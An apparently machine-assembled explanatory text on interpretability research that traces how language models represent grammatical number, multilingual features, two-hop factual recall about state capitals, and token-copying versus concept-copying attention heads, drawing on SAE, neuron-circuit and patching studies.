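One of Pythia-70M's plural latents seems to respond mainly to words for people. The tokens that activate it most strongly include "men", "women", "children" and many occupations, such as "farmers" and "engineers". A final "s" can't explain these activations, because "men" and "children" don't have one. The description "human plurals" is slightly too narrow, since "hospitals", "firms" and "cities" are also among the strongest tokens.

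This latent combines a linguistic feature, the plural, with something close to a concept, humanness. English verbs do not agree with their subjects in humanness, so knowing that the subject is human does not help in choosing "are". Removing the latent from the subject still affects the verb, with a strength of 0.53 to 0.56 depending on the sentences. A reader who saw only the latent's strongest tokens might label it "groups of people" and overlook its grammatical effect.

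Other plural latents respond to nouns from particular subject areas. One responds mostly to objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and another to art, learning and religion, as in "poems", "museums" and "churches". The tokens that activate the second latent most strongly also include "Davies" and "Richards", which are usually surnames, so spelling may play a part. Gemma and Llama each have one dominant plural latent in all three collections, so the division by subject may be specific to a small model or to its SAE.

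The model uses the plural-verb latent on the indirect route only when words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The men in the park are" but not in "The men are". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found a comparable split in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, which have two agreement mechanisms, one active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet has a single mechanism for both cases. Describing such a latent only as "plural" therefore leaves out when it has an effect.

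Pythia-70M also has latents that mark plural nouns but do not affect the verb. These latents may affect other words, since number also determines the choice between "this" and "these" or "it" and "they", but the experiment measured only verbs.

A latent can also change the verb when steered even though the model doesn't normally use it for agreement. One MLP latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers turned it up at the end of "The dogs that the woman sees". But without steering, its activation follows the number of "woman", not "dogs", so it cannot be how the model makes the verb agree with "dogs". To show that the model relies on a latent in a given sentence, a researcher has to check that it is active there without steering, as well as test what steering it does.

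### One plural for two languages

The tokens that Pythia-70M's plural-verb latent promotes most strongly through the unembedding include "são" and "sont", Portuguese and French for "they are", and "hanno", Italian for "they have". Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested whether English and Spanish share a representation of subject number. They found a direction for it in an attention head's output on English sentences, then added that direction to the same head's output while Gemma 2B processed Spanish sentences. This made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting the direction made it prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects.

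English and Spanish are related and have similar agreement, but the 23 languages in which Brinkmann and colleagues found shared latents also include Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used a separate probe for each language and grammatical property at the model's middle layer. Because they summed the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, a probe could detect that the sentence contained a plural but not which word was plural.

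To rank the latents by their influence on a probe, they used an estimate based on slopes:

effect ≈ (slope of the probe's score with respect to the latent) × (change in the latent)

To reduce the kind of error that Solinsky and Pakhomov met, they averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations.

Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual latents lowered the accuracy of the Llama probes to 64 percent, almost as low as the 61 percent with all of them ablated. A small set of latents therefore accounts for most of the drop across languages. The amount of sharing was similar in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, although more than 90 percent of Llama's training text was English and Aya's developers built it for these 23 languages. A model does not seem to need balanced training data to represent plural or past tense in a shared way across languages.

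Some of the shared latents belong to more than one category. The sets for two different categories overlap by 13.9 percent on average, but those for "singular" and "masculine" overlap by 40.6 percent. Many languages express these two together, as French does in "il", and a latent that responds to such words may not separate them.

### From the probe to the translation

These ablations tested only the probes, so Brinkmann and colleagues also had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one latent to an unusual value. They tried to change tense, number and gender, except gender in Turkish, which does not mark it. Each setting had 64 examples.

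Changing one latent often turned, for example, a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and it rarely changed other properties. For some categories, changing one latent was not enough. To decide whether a translation had changed, the researchers ran the finished text through the model again and applied the same probes. This is less independent than a human check, but still a better test than applying the probes to the altered activations.

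The researchers had to push latents well beyond their normal range and tune the values for each language and category, and the interventions sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some latents with a strong effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model generated.

The SAEs were themselves biased because they were trained mostly on English text. They preserved more of the model's performance in English and French (0.93, where 1 is full performance) than in Chinese (0.81). Such an SAE may have few latents for categories that English lacks, which would make the languages look more alike than they are. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists latents for one language or a few related ones, including some for Russian endings that mark case, number and gender.

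### Is the shared signal grammar or meaning?

A latent that activates on plurals in many languages could represent the concept of quantity rather than grammatical number. The two usually coincide, but nouns like "scissors" and "furniture" would help to separate them. "Scissors" takes a plural verb even for one object, and "furniture" takes a singular verb even for several chairs.

Comparing languages is another way to separate grammar from quantity. In Swedish, "he speaks" and "they speak" have the same verb form ("talar"), although the difference in meaning is the same as in Spanish. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) uses this kind of contrast in 29 languages and six models. It gives each model a prompt such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" and measures how much each attention head contributes to the right form.

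Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps of important heads had an average correlation of 0.59. A broader measure also covered Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs don't change this way. On that measure, the inflecting languages resembled each other much more than they resembled these four. English resembled the inflecting languages more in exactly the cases where its verbs change, as in "he speaks".

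If the heads represented only whether one person or several were meant, Swedish should have resembled Spanish more, so the result favours a grammatical explanation over one based on meaning. However, part of the low similarity could be noise, because the method has little difference to detect when both prompts call for the same verb form. The prompts are also conjugation exercises rather than ordinary sentences, and the study covers only attention heads.

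Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided SAEs, partly because SAEs also produce apparently interpretable latents in untrained models. Solinsky and Pakhomov had seen a related problem, since their SAEs reconstructed the vectors of an untrained Pythia-70M about as well as those of the trained one. Boguraev and colleagues instead trained a single direction *a*, of length 1, to switch the verb in one language:

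*b*′ = *b* + ((*s* − *b*)·*a*) *a*

Here *b* is the representation in the original sentence and *s* is the one in its paired sentence, which has the other grammatical number. The formula replaces the part of *b* along *a* with the corresponding part of *s* and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged. If *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (−2, 3) and *s* is (2, 5), the result is (2, 3).

The researchers then applied the direction to other languages. They used fifteen languages, but did not test number in all of them, since some, such as Chinese, do not mark it on verbs. In all four models, a direction learned in one language changed agreement in others significantly more than it affected unrelated tasks. The effect was stronger between languages with similar syntax. It also carried over to words outside the training examples, so a list of translations cannot explain it. Still, a successful transfer doesn't show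 that two languages have identical categories. Arabic has a dual form for exactly two things, and this method could not reveal how a model represents it.

These results show that a grammatical signal can be abstract, contrary to the idea that only concepts are. The plural signal covers irregular plurals such as "men" as well as regular ones such as "dogs", often works in more than one language, and can affect a verb several words away. It is still less abstract than a grammar book's "plural", because some latents depend on subject matter or word order and transfer weakens between dissimilar languages. A signal's effect is a better guide than its abstractness to whether it is grammatical, and this signal affects the form of a verb.

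### The form of the verb and the content of the claim

The score *B* compares the singular and plural forms of the same verb, such as "grows" and "grow", but never different verbs, such as "grow" and "sleep". It also falls when an intervention changes how likely a verb is in either form. Solinsky and Pakhomov designed it this way to separate number from the choice of verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà likewise found that switching the number left the model's most likely next words mostly unchanged, apart from the verbs.

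The path from "men" to "are" therefore explains only a verb's ending or the choice between two verb forms, not whether the men are playing chess or asleep, or whether the sentence is true. A model could get the agreement right in "The men in the park are made of glass" even though the sentence is false.

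## Verb agreement and state capitals traced in one model

Tracing grammatical number from noun to verb shows how a model handles form. Comparing this with how it handles knowledge requires tracing both in one model by the same method. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using the base model for subject-verb agreement and the instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for questions about state capitals.

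Their circuits consist of neurons in the model's feed-forward parts. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 of these neurons each, or about 459,000 in all. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's representation.

### Scoring the neurons

Circuit tracing starts with a quantity to explain. For agreement, this quantity is *m*, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Each neuron then gets an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to *m*:

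attribution = (activation in the sentence − activation in the paired sentence) × (slope of *m* with respect to the activation)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and *m* rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest attributions.

Estimates based on a single slope can miss important units, as they did in Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues first averaged the slope over several points, as Brinkmann and colleagues had done, but got smaller circuits with a newer method, RelP. RelP treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for each sentence, for example by holding each head's attention weights fixed. They used this simplified model only to score the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

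### Faithfulness and completeness

A good circuit should produce the behaviour without the other neurons, and the behaviour should disappear without the circuit. Two measures test this:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m*₀) / (*m* of the full model − *m*₀)

completeness = (*m* without the circuit − *m*₀) / (*m* of the full model − *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the value after ablating every neuron by setting its activation to its average over the dataset.

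Suppose the full model scores "are" 5 points higher than "is", and 1 point higher with every neuron ablated. If the difference is 4.8 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.8 - 1) / (5 - 1) = 0.95. If the difference is 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, its completeness is (1.2 - 1) / (5 - 1) = 0.05. Despite the name, completeness should be close to 0. If both scores were high, the circuit would reproduce the behaviour, but the rest of the model could also produce it without the circuit.

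### Verb agreement with about 200 neurons

The agreement test has four types of sentence, each of which stops just before the verb.

| Position of the verb | Sentence | Paired sentence |
|---|---|---|
| right after the subject | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
| after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |
| after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
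| inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |

For each type, Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs and tested the circuit on 40 others. On average across the four types, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. They counted a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

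The model needs more than these 200 neurons for agreement. The ablated neurons keep their average activations, and all sentences of one type have their subject in the same place, so the averages can still carry information about where the subject is and that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons account for the choice between singular and plural within a known sentence pattern. They also don't include the attention heads, which move the grammatical number from the subject to the last token. RelP holds attention fixed, so its scores ignore any effect a neuron has on where the heads attend. The results therefore don't explain how the model finds the subject, a step that Solinsky and Pakhomov also could not explain in Pythia-70M.

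The circuit also has too many connections for anyone to read in a diagram. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections instead of neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness.

For sentences with a prepositional phrase, the paper examines a larger circuit of 500 neurons. At the subject and the preposition after it, the important neurons are generally in the middle layers and encode the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, they are in the final layers and encode the verb's number. Pythia-70M also turned a noun signal into a verb signal. In the model traced here, one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English plural acronyms such as "EVs". Another, in layer 29, is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch, though some other verbs activate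 it too.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The factual task consists of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the question never mentions Texas. If the model takes the first step internally, some of its neurons should represent Texas.

For this question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions. They hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

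| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions cover | Top answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 6 | "capital" in English, capitals in several languages, Washington, D.C. | changed |
| state | 6 | "state" in English, states in several languages, statehood | unchanged |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | changed |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | the capital of another state |
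| say a capital | 4 | all four mention "capital" | changed |
| say Austin | 3 | one mentions words ending in "un" | changed |

The changes matched the role the researchers had proposed for each group. The clearest result came from suppressing the Texas group, after which the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of Texas as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Austin."

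Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The model may represent the same information elsewhere, or the information may be unnecessary because "capital" and "Dallas" already narrow the answer considerably. High attribution and a fitting description are therefore not enough to show that a group matters for the final answer.

One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had a large effect by itself. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions, and on most of them they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This test is more convincing than steering the six groups because it covers many questions besides the one about Dallas. "Texas" is a wrong answer but a correct intermediate step, so the intervention seems to block the step from state to capital without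 removing the model's information about Dallas.

### The same question in Claude

The Dallas question comes from an earlier experiment by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder and used its units rather than the model's neurons. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the computation of the feed-forward layers with units that are mostly inactive.

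The six groups in Llama match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Both models thus seem to use Texas as an intermediate step in producing the answer Austin, even though they come from different companies and were studied through different kinds of unit. That makes it less likely that the transcoder created this step.

However, the match between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the categories from the Claude experiment when they picked their 23 neurons. Someone without that knowledge might have sorted the 257 neurons differently. The steering results depend less on this choice, because steering could have left the model's answer unchanged, as it did for "state".

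### Form inside the knowledge circuit

The "capital" and "state" groups in the capitals circuit each contain one neuron specific to English and another that responds in several languages. By the translation test, only the multilingual neurons are candidates for representing a concept. The English ones seem to be tied to the words "capital" and "state". The circuit uses both kinds, so it isn't purely conceptual.

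The layer-23 neuron that switches capitals to states has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". If that is accurate, the neuron responds to a particular verb form in a particular subject area. It affects the content of the answer, so by the standard applied to the plural signal, it belongs with the concepts. The question about Dallas contains "is", but the model answers after the word "Answer:", so the description probably covers only part of what activates the neuron.

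The neuron for words ending in "un" is harder to explain. It belongs to the "say Austin" group, but "Austin" ends in "in". The neuron's description may be wrong, or the neuron may respond to a wider set of similar endings. Either way, the model still has to output the city's name after it has selected the city, so it makes sense for the last layers to contain neurons tied to spelling.

The choice of *m* probably adds to the mixture. For agreement, *m* compares two forms of one verb, which cancels most of what they share. For the capitals, *m* is the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. A neuron that raises the score of any capitalised name could increase this sum without representing anything about Texas. The two circuit sizes, about 200 and 257, are therefore not comparable. To isolate the factual step, *m* could be the score of "Austin" minus the score of another capital,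 such as "Sacramento".

None of the 23 hand-picked neurons appears among the roughly 90 that the paper lists for agreement across a prepositional phrase. This is weak evidence that the core of each circuit is specific to its task, because the researchers picked the 23 for their relevance to capitals, and some of the other 234 neurons could also contribute to agreement.

### Factual and grammatical relations in earlier models

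An earlier paper, *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024), also found a difference between factual and grammatical tasks. It studied prompts such as "Given France, the capital of this country is" and distinguished the subject, here meaning the thing the prompt asks about (France), from the relation (being the capital of).

They added noise to the embedding of either the subject or the relation, which made the right answer less likely. Then they restored one representation at a time to its original value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

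effect = *P*(answer after restoring) − *P*(answer with noise)

At the last token in Mistral-7b-instruct, neither the relation (capital) nor the country had an effect in layers 0 to 3. Only the relation had an effect in layers 4 to 15, and both did from layer 16 onwards. It seems that the model encodes that the question is about a capital before it uses the country.

The researchers tested this by copying the last token's representations from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt that asked something else about a second country. When the last copied layer was between 9 and 17, the model gave the second country's capital 88.3 percent of the time. When the copy included later layers, this share fell to 3.3 percent, and the model gave the first country's capital 94.1 percent of the time. Copying the earlier layers therefore transferred the relation between a country and its capital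 without the first country itself, which was transferred when later layers were included.

Grammatical tasks did not follow these stages. When the model had to produce the past tense or comparative of a word, the word had a clear effect from the first layer, while the effect of the relation rose gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can apply a grammatical rule without using many layers to work out what the word means.

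Spelling may be a simpler explanation. "Walked" contains "walk", whereas "Paris" has little in common with "France", so information about the input word can help with a past tense almost at once. Prompt order also matters, because the gap between the effects of the relation and the subject shrank when a factual prompt gave the relation first. The result is a reason to expect that grammar and facts are processed differently, but the researchers report it as a limitation of their method and did not repeat the copying experiment on grammatical tasks.

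The two circuits in Llama 3.1 look more alike in the late layers. The strongest neurons for verb number, which most directly promote "have" over "has", are in layers 29 to 31, and the "say Austin" neurons are in layers 30 and 31. Probes can detect grammatical errors in a model's middle layers, but that does not mean the model finishes using grammar that early.

### Neurons picked by hand

A researcher who chooses 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions risks finding a story they already had in mind. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such risks to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting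 for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues report that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. They recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For the Dallas circuit, one alternative is that steering any 23 neurons with similar attributions would change the answer about as much. A separate check would be to have people sort the neurons without knowing the question.

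Arora and colleagues ran such a check for adding two numbers below 100, but not for the capitals experiment. They looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum, and found at least one for each of the ten digits. Some separated their digit from the others almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. They then repeated the search for the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the AUC stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The search therefore doesn't find a neuron for every property a researcher might propose.

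The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand before studying these circuits. Those neurons were active in every dataset and at many tokens, so they seemed to provide nothing specific to the task. Removing them is reasonable when looking for neurons about Texas, but the resulting circuit doesn't fully explain how the model produces its answer.

### What the descriptions miss

The addition task also shows a weakness in the automatic descriptions. One neuron contributes almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about years in discussions of American presidents and historical timelines. The description mentions years ending in 7, such as 2017, but a reader looking for arithmetic would probably overlook this hint.

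Descriptions of the agreement neurons have the same problem. The neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages is described in terms of "words indicating qualities or categories", and a neuron for plural subjects such as "they" is described in terms of "direct references to objects or concepts". Arora and colleagues recognised the grammatical role of these neurons only after reading the passages that activated them most. Some of the mismatch may come from further training, since the descriptions come from the Instruct model and the agreement circuit is in the base model.

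These errors fit the bias that Feldhus and Kopf suspect in automatic descriptions, which may capture city names better than verb agreement. Some of the 234 unselected neurons in the Dallas circuit may therefore have a grammatical role that their descriptions omit.

Another objection is that the descriptions are based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small percentage of its causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

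Tigges and colleagues found instead that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when they are strongly active, with activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The two results may be compatible, since the top 3 percent of activations covers far more text than the few passages that activate a neuron most. A description based on those few passages could still miss most of what the neuron does.

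Tigges and colleagues produced better descriptions by having AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a replacement could repair.

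### Neurons or latents

Using neurons goes against several years of practice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Its best-known example is an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with SAE latents put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward part, where every number mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. Using the neurons' own activations made the agreement circuits about 100 times smaller. When the researchers also used RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE latents. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

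Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features because they are part of the model. An SAE only approximates a representation, and the part it fails to reconstruct may contain something the model uses. A separate SAE also has to be trained for each model. But neurons aren't necessarily as easy to understand as SAE features just because their circuits are as small. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

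Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a stronger claim about what neurons mean. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main role. About 7 percent have two related roles, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one role.

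In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which has the same meaning but does not contain those letters. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. If so, a neuron with "one main job" can still respond to both a spelling and a concept.

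Shone and Dunlap, writing for Anthropic three years after *Towards Monosemanticity*, also defend neurons. They report that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The result for the single neuron in layer 23 is consistent with this, because switching from "Austin" to "Texas" changes which related fact the model gives.

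Researchers still dispute how many neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neurons they tested, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, even though the share needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. A circuit of 200 neurons is possible only because it has to explain one narrow choice while the other neurons are set to their average values. Explaining everything the model predicts at a token would take far more neurons.

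Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons may therefore be a good starting point for an engineer with no labelled data, but a trained classifier is usually better for detecting a property that already has labels.

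## Copying a word and copying its meaning

The neuron circuits for verb agreement and state capitals leave out the attention heads, which move information between tokens. The heads that let a model repeat earlier text are good for studying this movement, because a model can repeat a word in two ways. It can copy the word's tokens one by one, or copy the word's meaning and then write a word that expresses it. Copying the tokens requires only surface form, a third kind of information alongside linguistic features and concepts.

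### Induction heads

Suppose that a text mentions a waxwing, a kind of bird, and that the model splits the word into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" turns up again later, "ax" is a good guess for the next token. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describe how a model makes this guess in three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it, so the representation of "ax" shows that "w" came first.
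2. At the second "w", another head, the induction head, attends to the token that followed the first "w", which is "ax".
3. The induction head raises the score of "ax" as the next token.

These steps work for any sequence, including nonsense, but not for translation. The French "pommes de terre" takes several tokens and "potatoes" takes two, "pot" and "atoes", so a model translating the phrase has no earlier "pot" to copy.

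Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, therefore looked for a second type of induction head that copies a whole word at once. The idea comes from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries understand written words but can no longer work out their sounds from the letters. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". Psychologists explain such errors by proposing two routes for reading, one from letters to sounds and one from whole words to meanings.

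### The test with "waxwing"

The search for these heads used two prompts and relied on patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and measuring the change in output.

| Prompt | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| clean | random tokens, then "w", "ax", "wing" | the same random tokens, then "w" |
| corrupted | different random tokens | as in the clean prompt |

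In the clean prompt, the model can find "ax" by looking back at the first line. In the corrupted prompt, it has nothing to copy. Feucht and colleagues took the output of one head at the last random token of the second line, just before "w", and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted run. They then measured how much the probability of "ax" rose after "w", and averaged this over 1,024 words and names:

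concept-copying score = average of [ *P*(second token, patched) − *P*(second token, corrupted) ]

For the other score, they replaced the words with random tokens and measured the first token instead of the second:

token-copying score = average of [ *P*(first token, patched) − *P*(first token, corrupted) ]

The concept-copying score uses the token after next because both types of head should raise the probability of the next one. A head that copies single tokens can supply the next token at the patched position, "w", but should not supply "ax". If its output also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably passed on information about the whole word.

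A head could also pass this test by copying several tokens in a row, whatever they mean. When Feucht and colleagues measured the second token of random sequences, the largest effects were at most a third of those for real words and names. They treat this as preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

The effects are very small. The best concept head in Llama-2-7B, head 1 in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next best head. Small effects are expected when only one head receives information about the word, but they make the scores more useful for ranking heads than for showing what the heads do.

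Attention provides a separate check. When Llama-2-7B repeats "the false azure in the windowpane" and has reached the last "the", its token heads attend to "window", the next token. Its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of "windowpane". Only at that token has the model processed the whole word, and earlier research found that models tend to store a word's meaning there. Across the heads of Llama-2-7B, token-copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (*r* = 0.63) and concept-copying scores with attention to the end of the word (*r* = 0.44), though a few heads do both.

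In these experiments, a concept is the meaning of one word or name from a dataset of facts about subjects such as "Paul Chambers". The experiments don't test concepts like positive sentiment, which a whole passage can express without using any particular word.

### Lists of ten words

Feucht and colleagues tested what the heads contribute by ablating the highest-ranked heads of each type. They gave each model a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers filled in, and the model had to supply the tenth. In the translation task, for example, the tenth French word might be "saumons" and the answer "salmon". Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

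| Task | Example | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| translation | saumons → salmon | much worse | little change |
| synonyms and antonyms | messy → neat | much worse | little change |
| capital letters | recover → RECOVER | little change | little change |
| copying English words | recover → recover | little change | little change |
| copying nonsense | ercase → ercase | little change | much worse |

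The gap between translation and copying nonsense was widest when about 80 concept heads were ablated, out of the model's 1,024 heads. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use either route. Nonsense has no meaning to copy, and a French word and its English translation usually have different tokens, so copying nonsense and translating each depend on one route.

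The researchers had picked the concept heads using words of several tokens, so the difference between concept heads and token heads might have reflected word length rather than meaning and form. To check, they repeated some tasks in Llama-2-7B with words of a fixed number of tokens. For single-token words, ablating the concept heads still harmed translation more than it harmed exact copying, but the gap was smaller, so token heads may also help to translate short words. The gap was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

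In all four models, ablating concept heads harmed the tasks that depend on meaning much more than the others. The rest of the pattern was less consistent:

- In Llama-3-8B, writing words in capitals seems to depend on both types of head.
- In OLMo-2-7B, ablating concept heads also harmed the copying of nonsense, so the two sets probably overlap more.
- In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms.

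Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result. They note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the other models, and suggest that its two types of head may still be partly fused.

That raises the possibility that concept heads develop out of token heads. Some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7B did have high token-copying scores earlier in training, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia. Sahin and colleagues later trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on tokens it could have predicted by copying a repeated sequence. The model was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random tokens, but it still developed concept heads. Concept heads therefore don't seem to require training on exact copying, although the model still had some weak token heads.

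### Paraphrasing instead of copying

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. In one example, "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" became "many times". Llama-3-8B similarly replaced a four-line Python loop that picks out every second item of a list with a single line that does the same thing.

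These examples are individual outputs, and they do not always preserve the original meaning. Llama-2-7B left out the phrase "not without pleasure". OLMo-2-7B wrote about rereading the poet's lines, while the original was about rereading comments on them. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8B rewrote the code correctly. Pythia's paraphrases were poor with 32 heads ablated, and it copied more faithfully with 16. The ablation shows that exact copying depends on the token heads. To show how much meaning the remaining heads preserve, one would need to measure how often the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

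### Moving a meaning between languages

If concept heads copy meanings, their output for a word should be usable in any language the model can write. Feucht and colleagues tested this by prompting Llama-2-7B to translate the Spanish "niño" (child) into Italian and, in a second prompt, to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they copied the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

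The intervention worked best with about 80 heads. In the slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026), the success rate is almost 40 percent, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese. The failures may therefore be due more to the model's limited Chinese than to the heads.

A different set, called function vector heads, carries information about which task the model should perform. Copying their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model write the same word in English instead of Russian, whereas copying the concept heads' outputs changed the word's meaning and kept the language. The separation isn't complete. In both Llama models, the best concept head is also the best function vector head, and copying the function vector heads' outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt did not make the model switch from Chinese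 to Italian.

The experiment builds on *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), in which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues patched whole representations rather than the outputs of selected heads. They gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one asking for the Italian word for "book" and the other for the Chinese word for "lemon". They copied the last token's representation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

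| Layer copied | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| from about 17 | "book" in Italian |

At the last token, the model therefore determines the output language before it brings in the word's meaning. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall in several languages found the reverse order.

These results fit two explanations. The model could represent "book" in a form shared by all languages, or it could have a separate representation for each language and a separate way of translating between each pair. Averaging can tell them apart. If the representation of a word is roughly a sum,

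representation = meaning + language

then averaging the representations of "book" from several languages leaves the meaning unchanged and blends only the language parts. If each language has its own version of the meaning, the average should be a muddle that the model can't use.

Dumas and colleagues averaged representations from prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and inserted the average at the word to be translated in a French–Chinese prompt. The average gave the correct Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than a representation from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. The improvement also appeared in five other models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Models also wrote definitions from the averaged representations that were about as good as those they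 wrote from the word itself.

Dumas and colleagues tested only simple words. They did not test words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared representation is most likely for things that every language has a word for, so these results may not extend to other words.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The circuit they traced has three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. They replaced each part separately.

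| Part replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| operation | synonym | a word like "small", in the language of the prompt |
| word | "hot" | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
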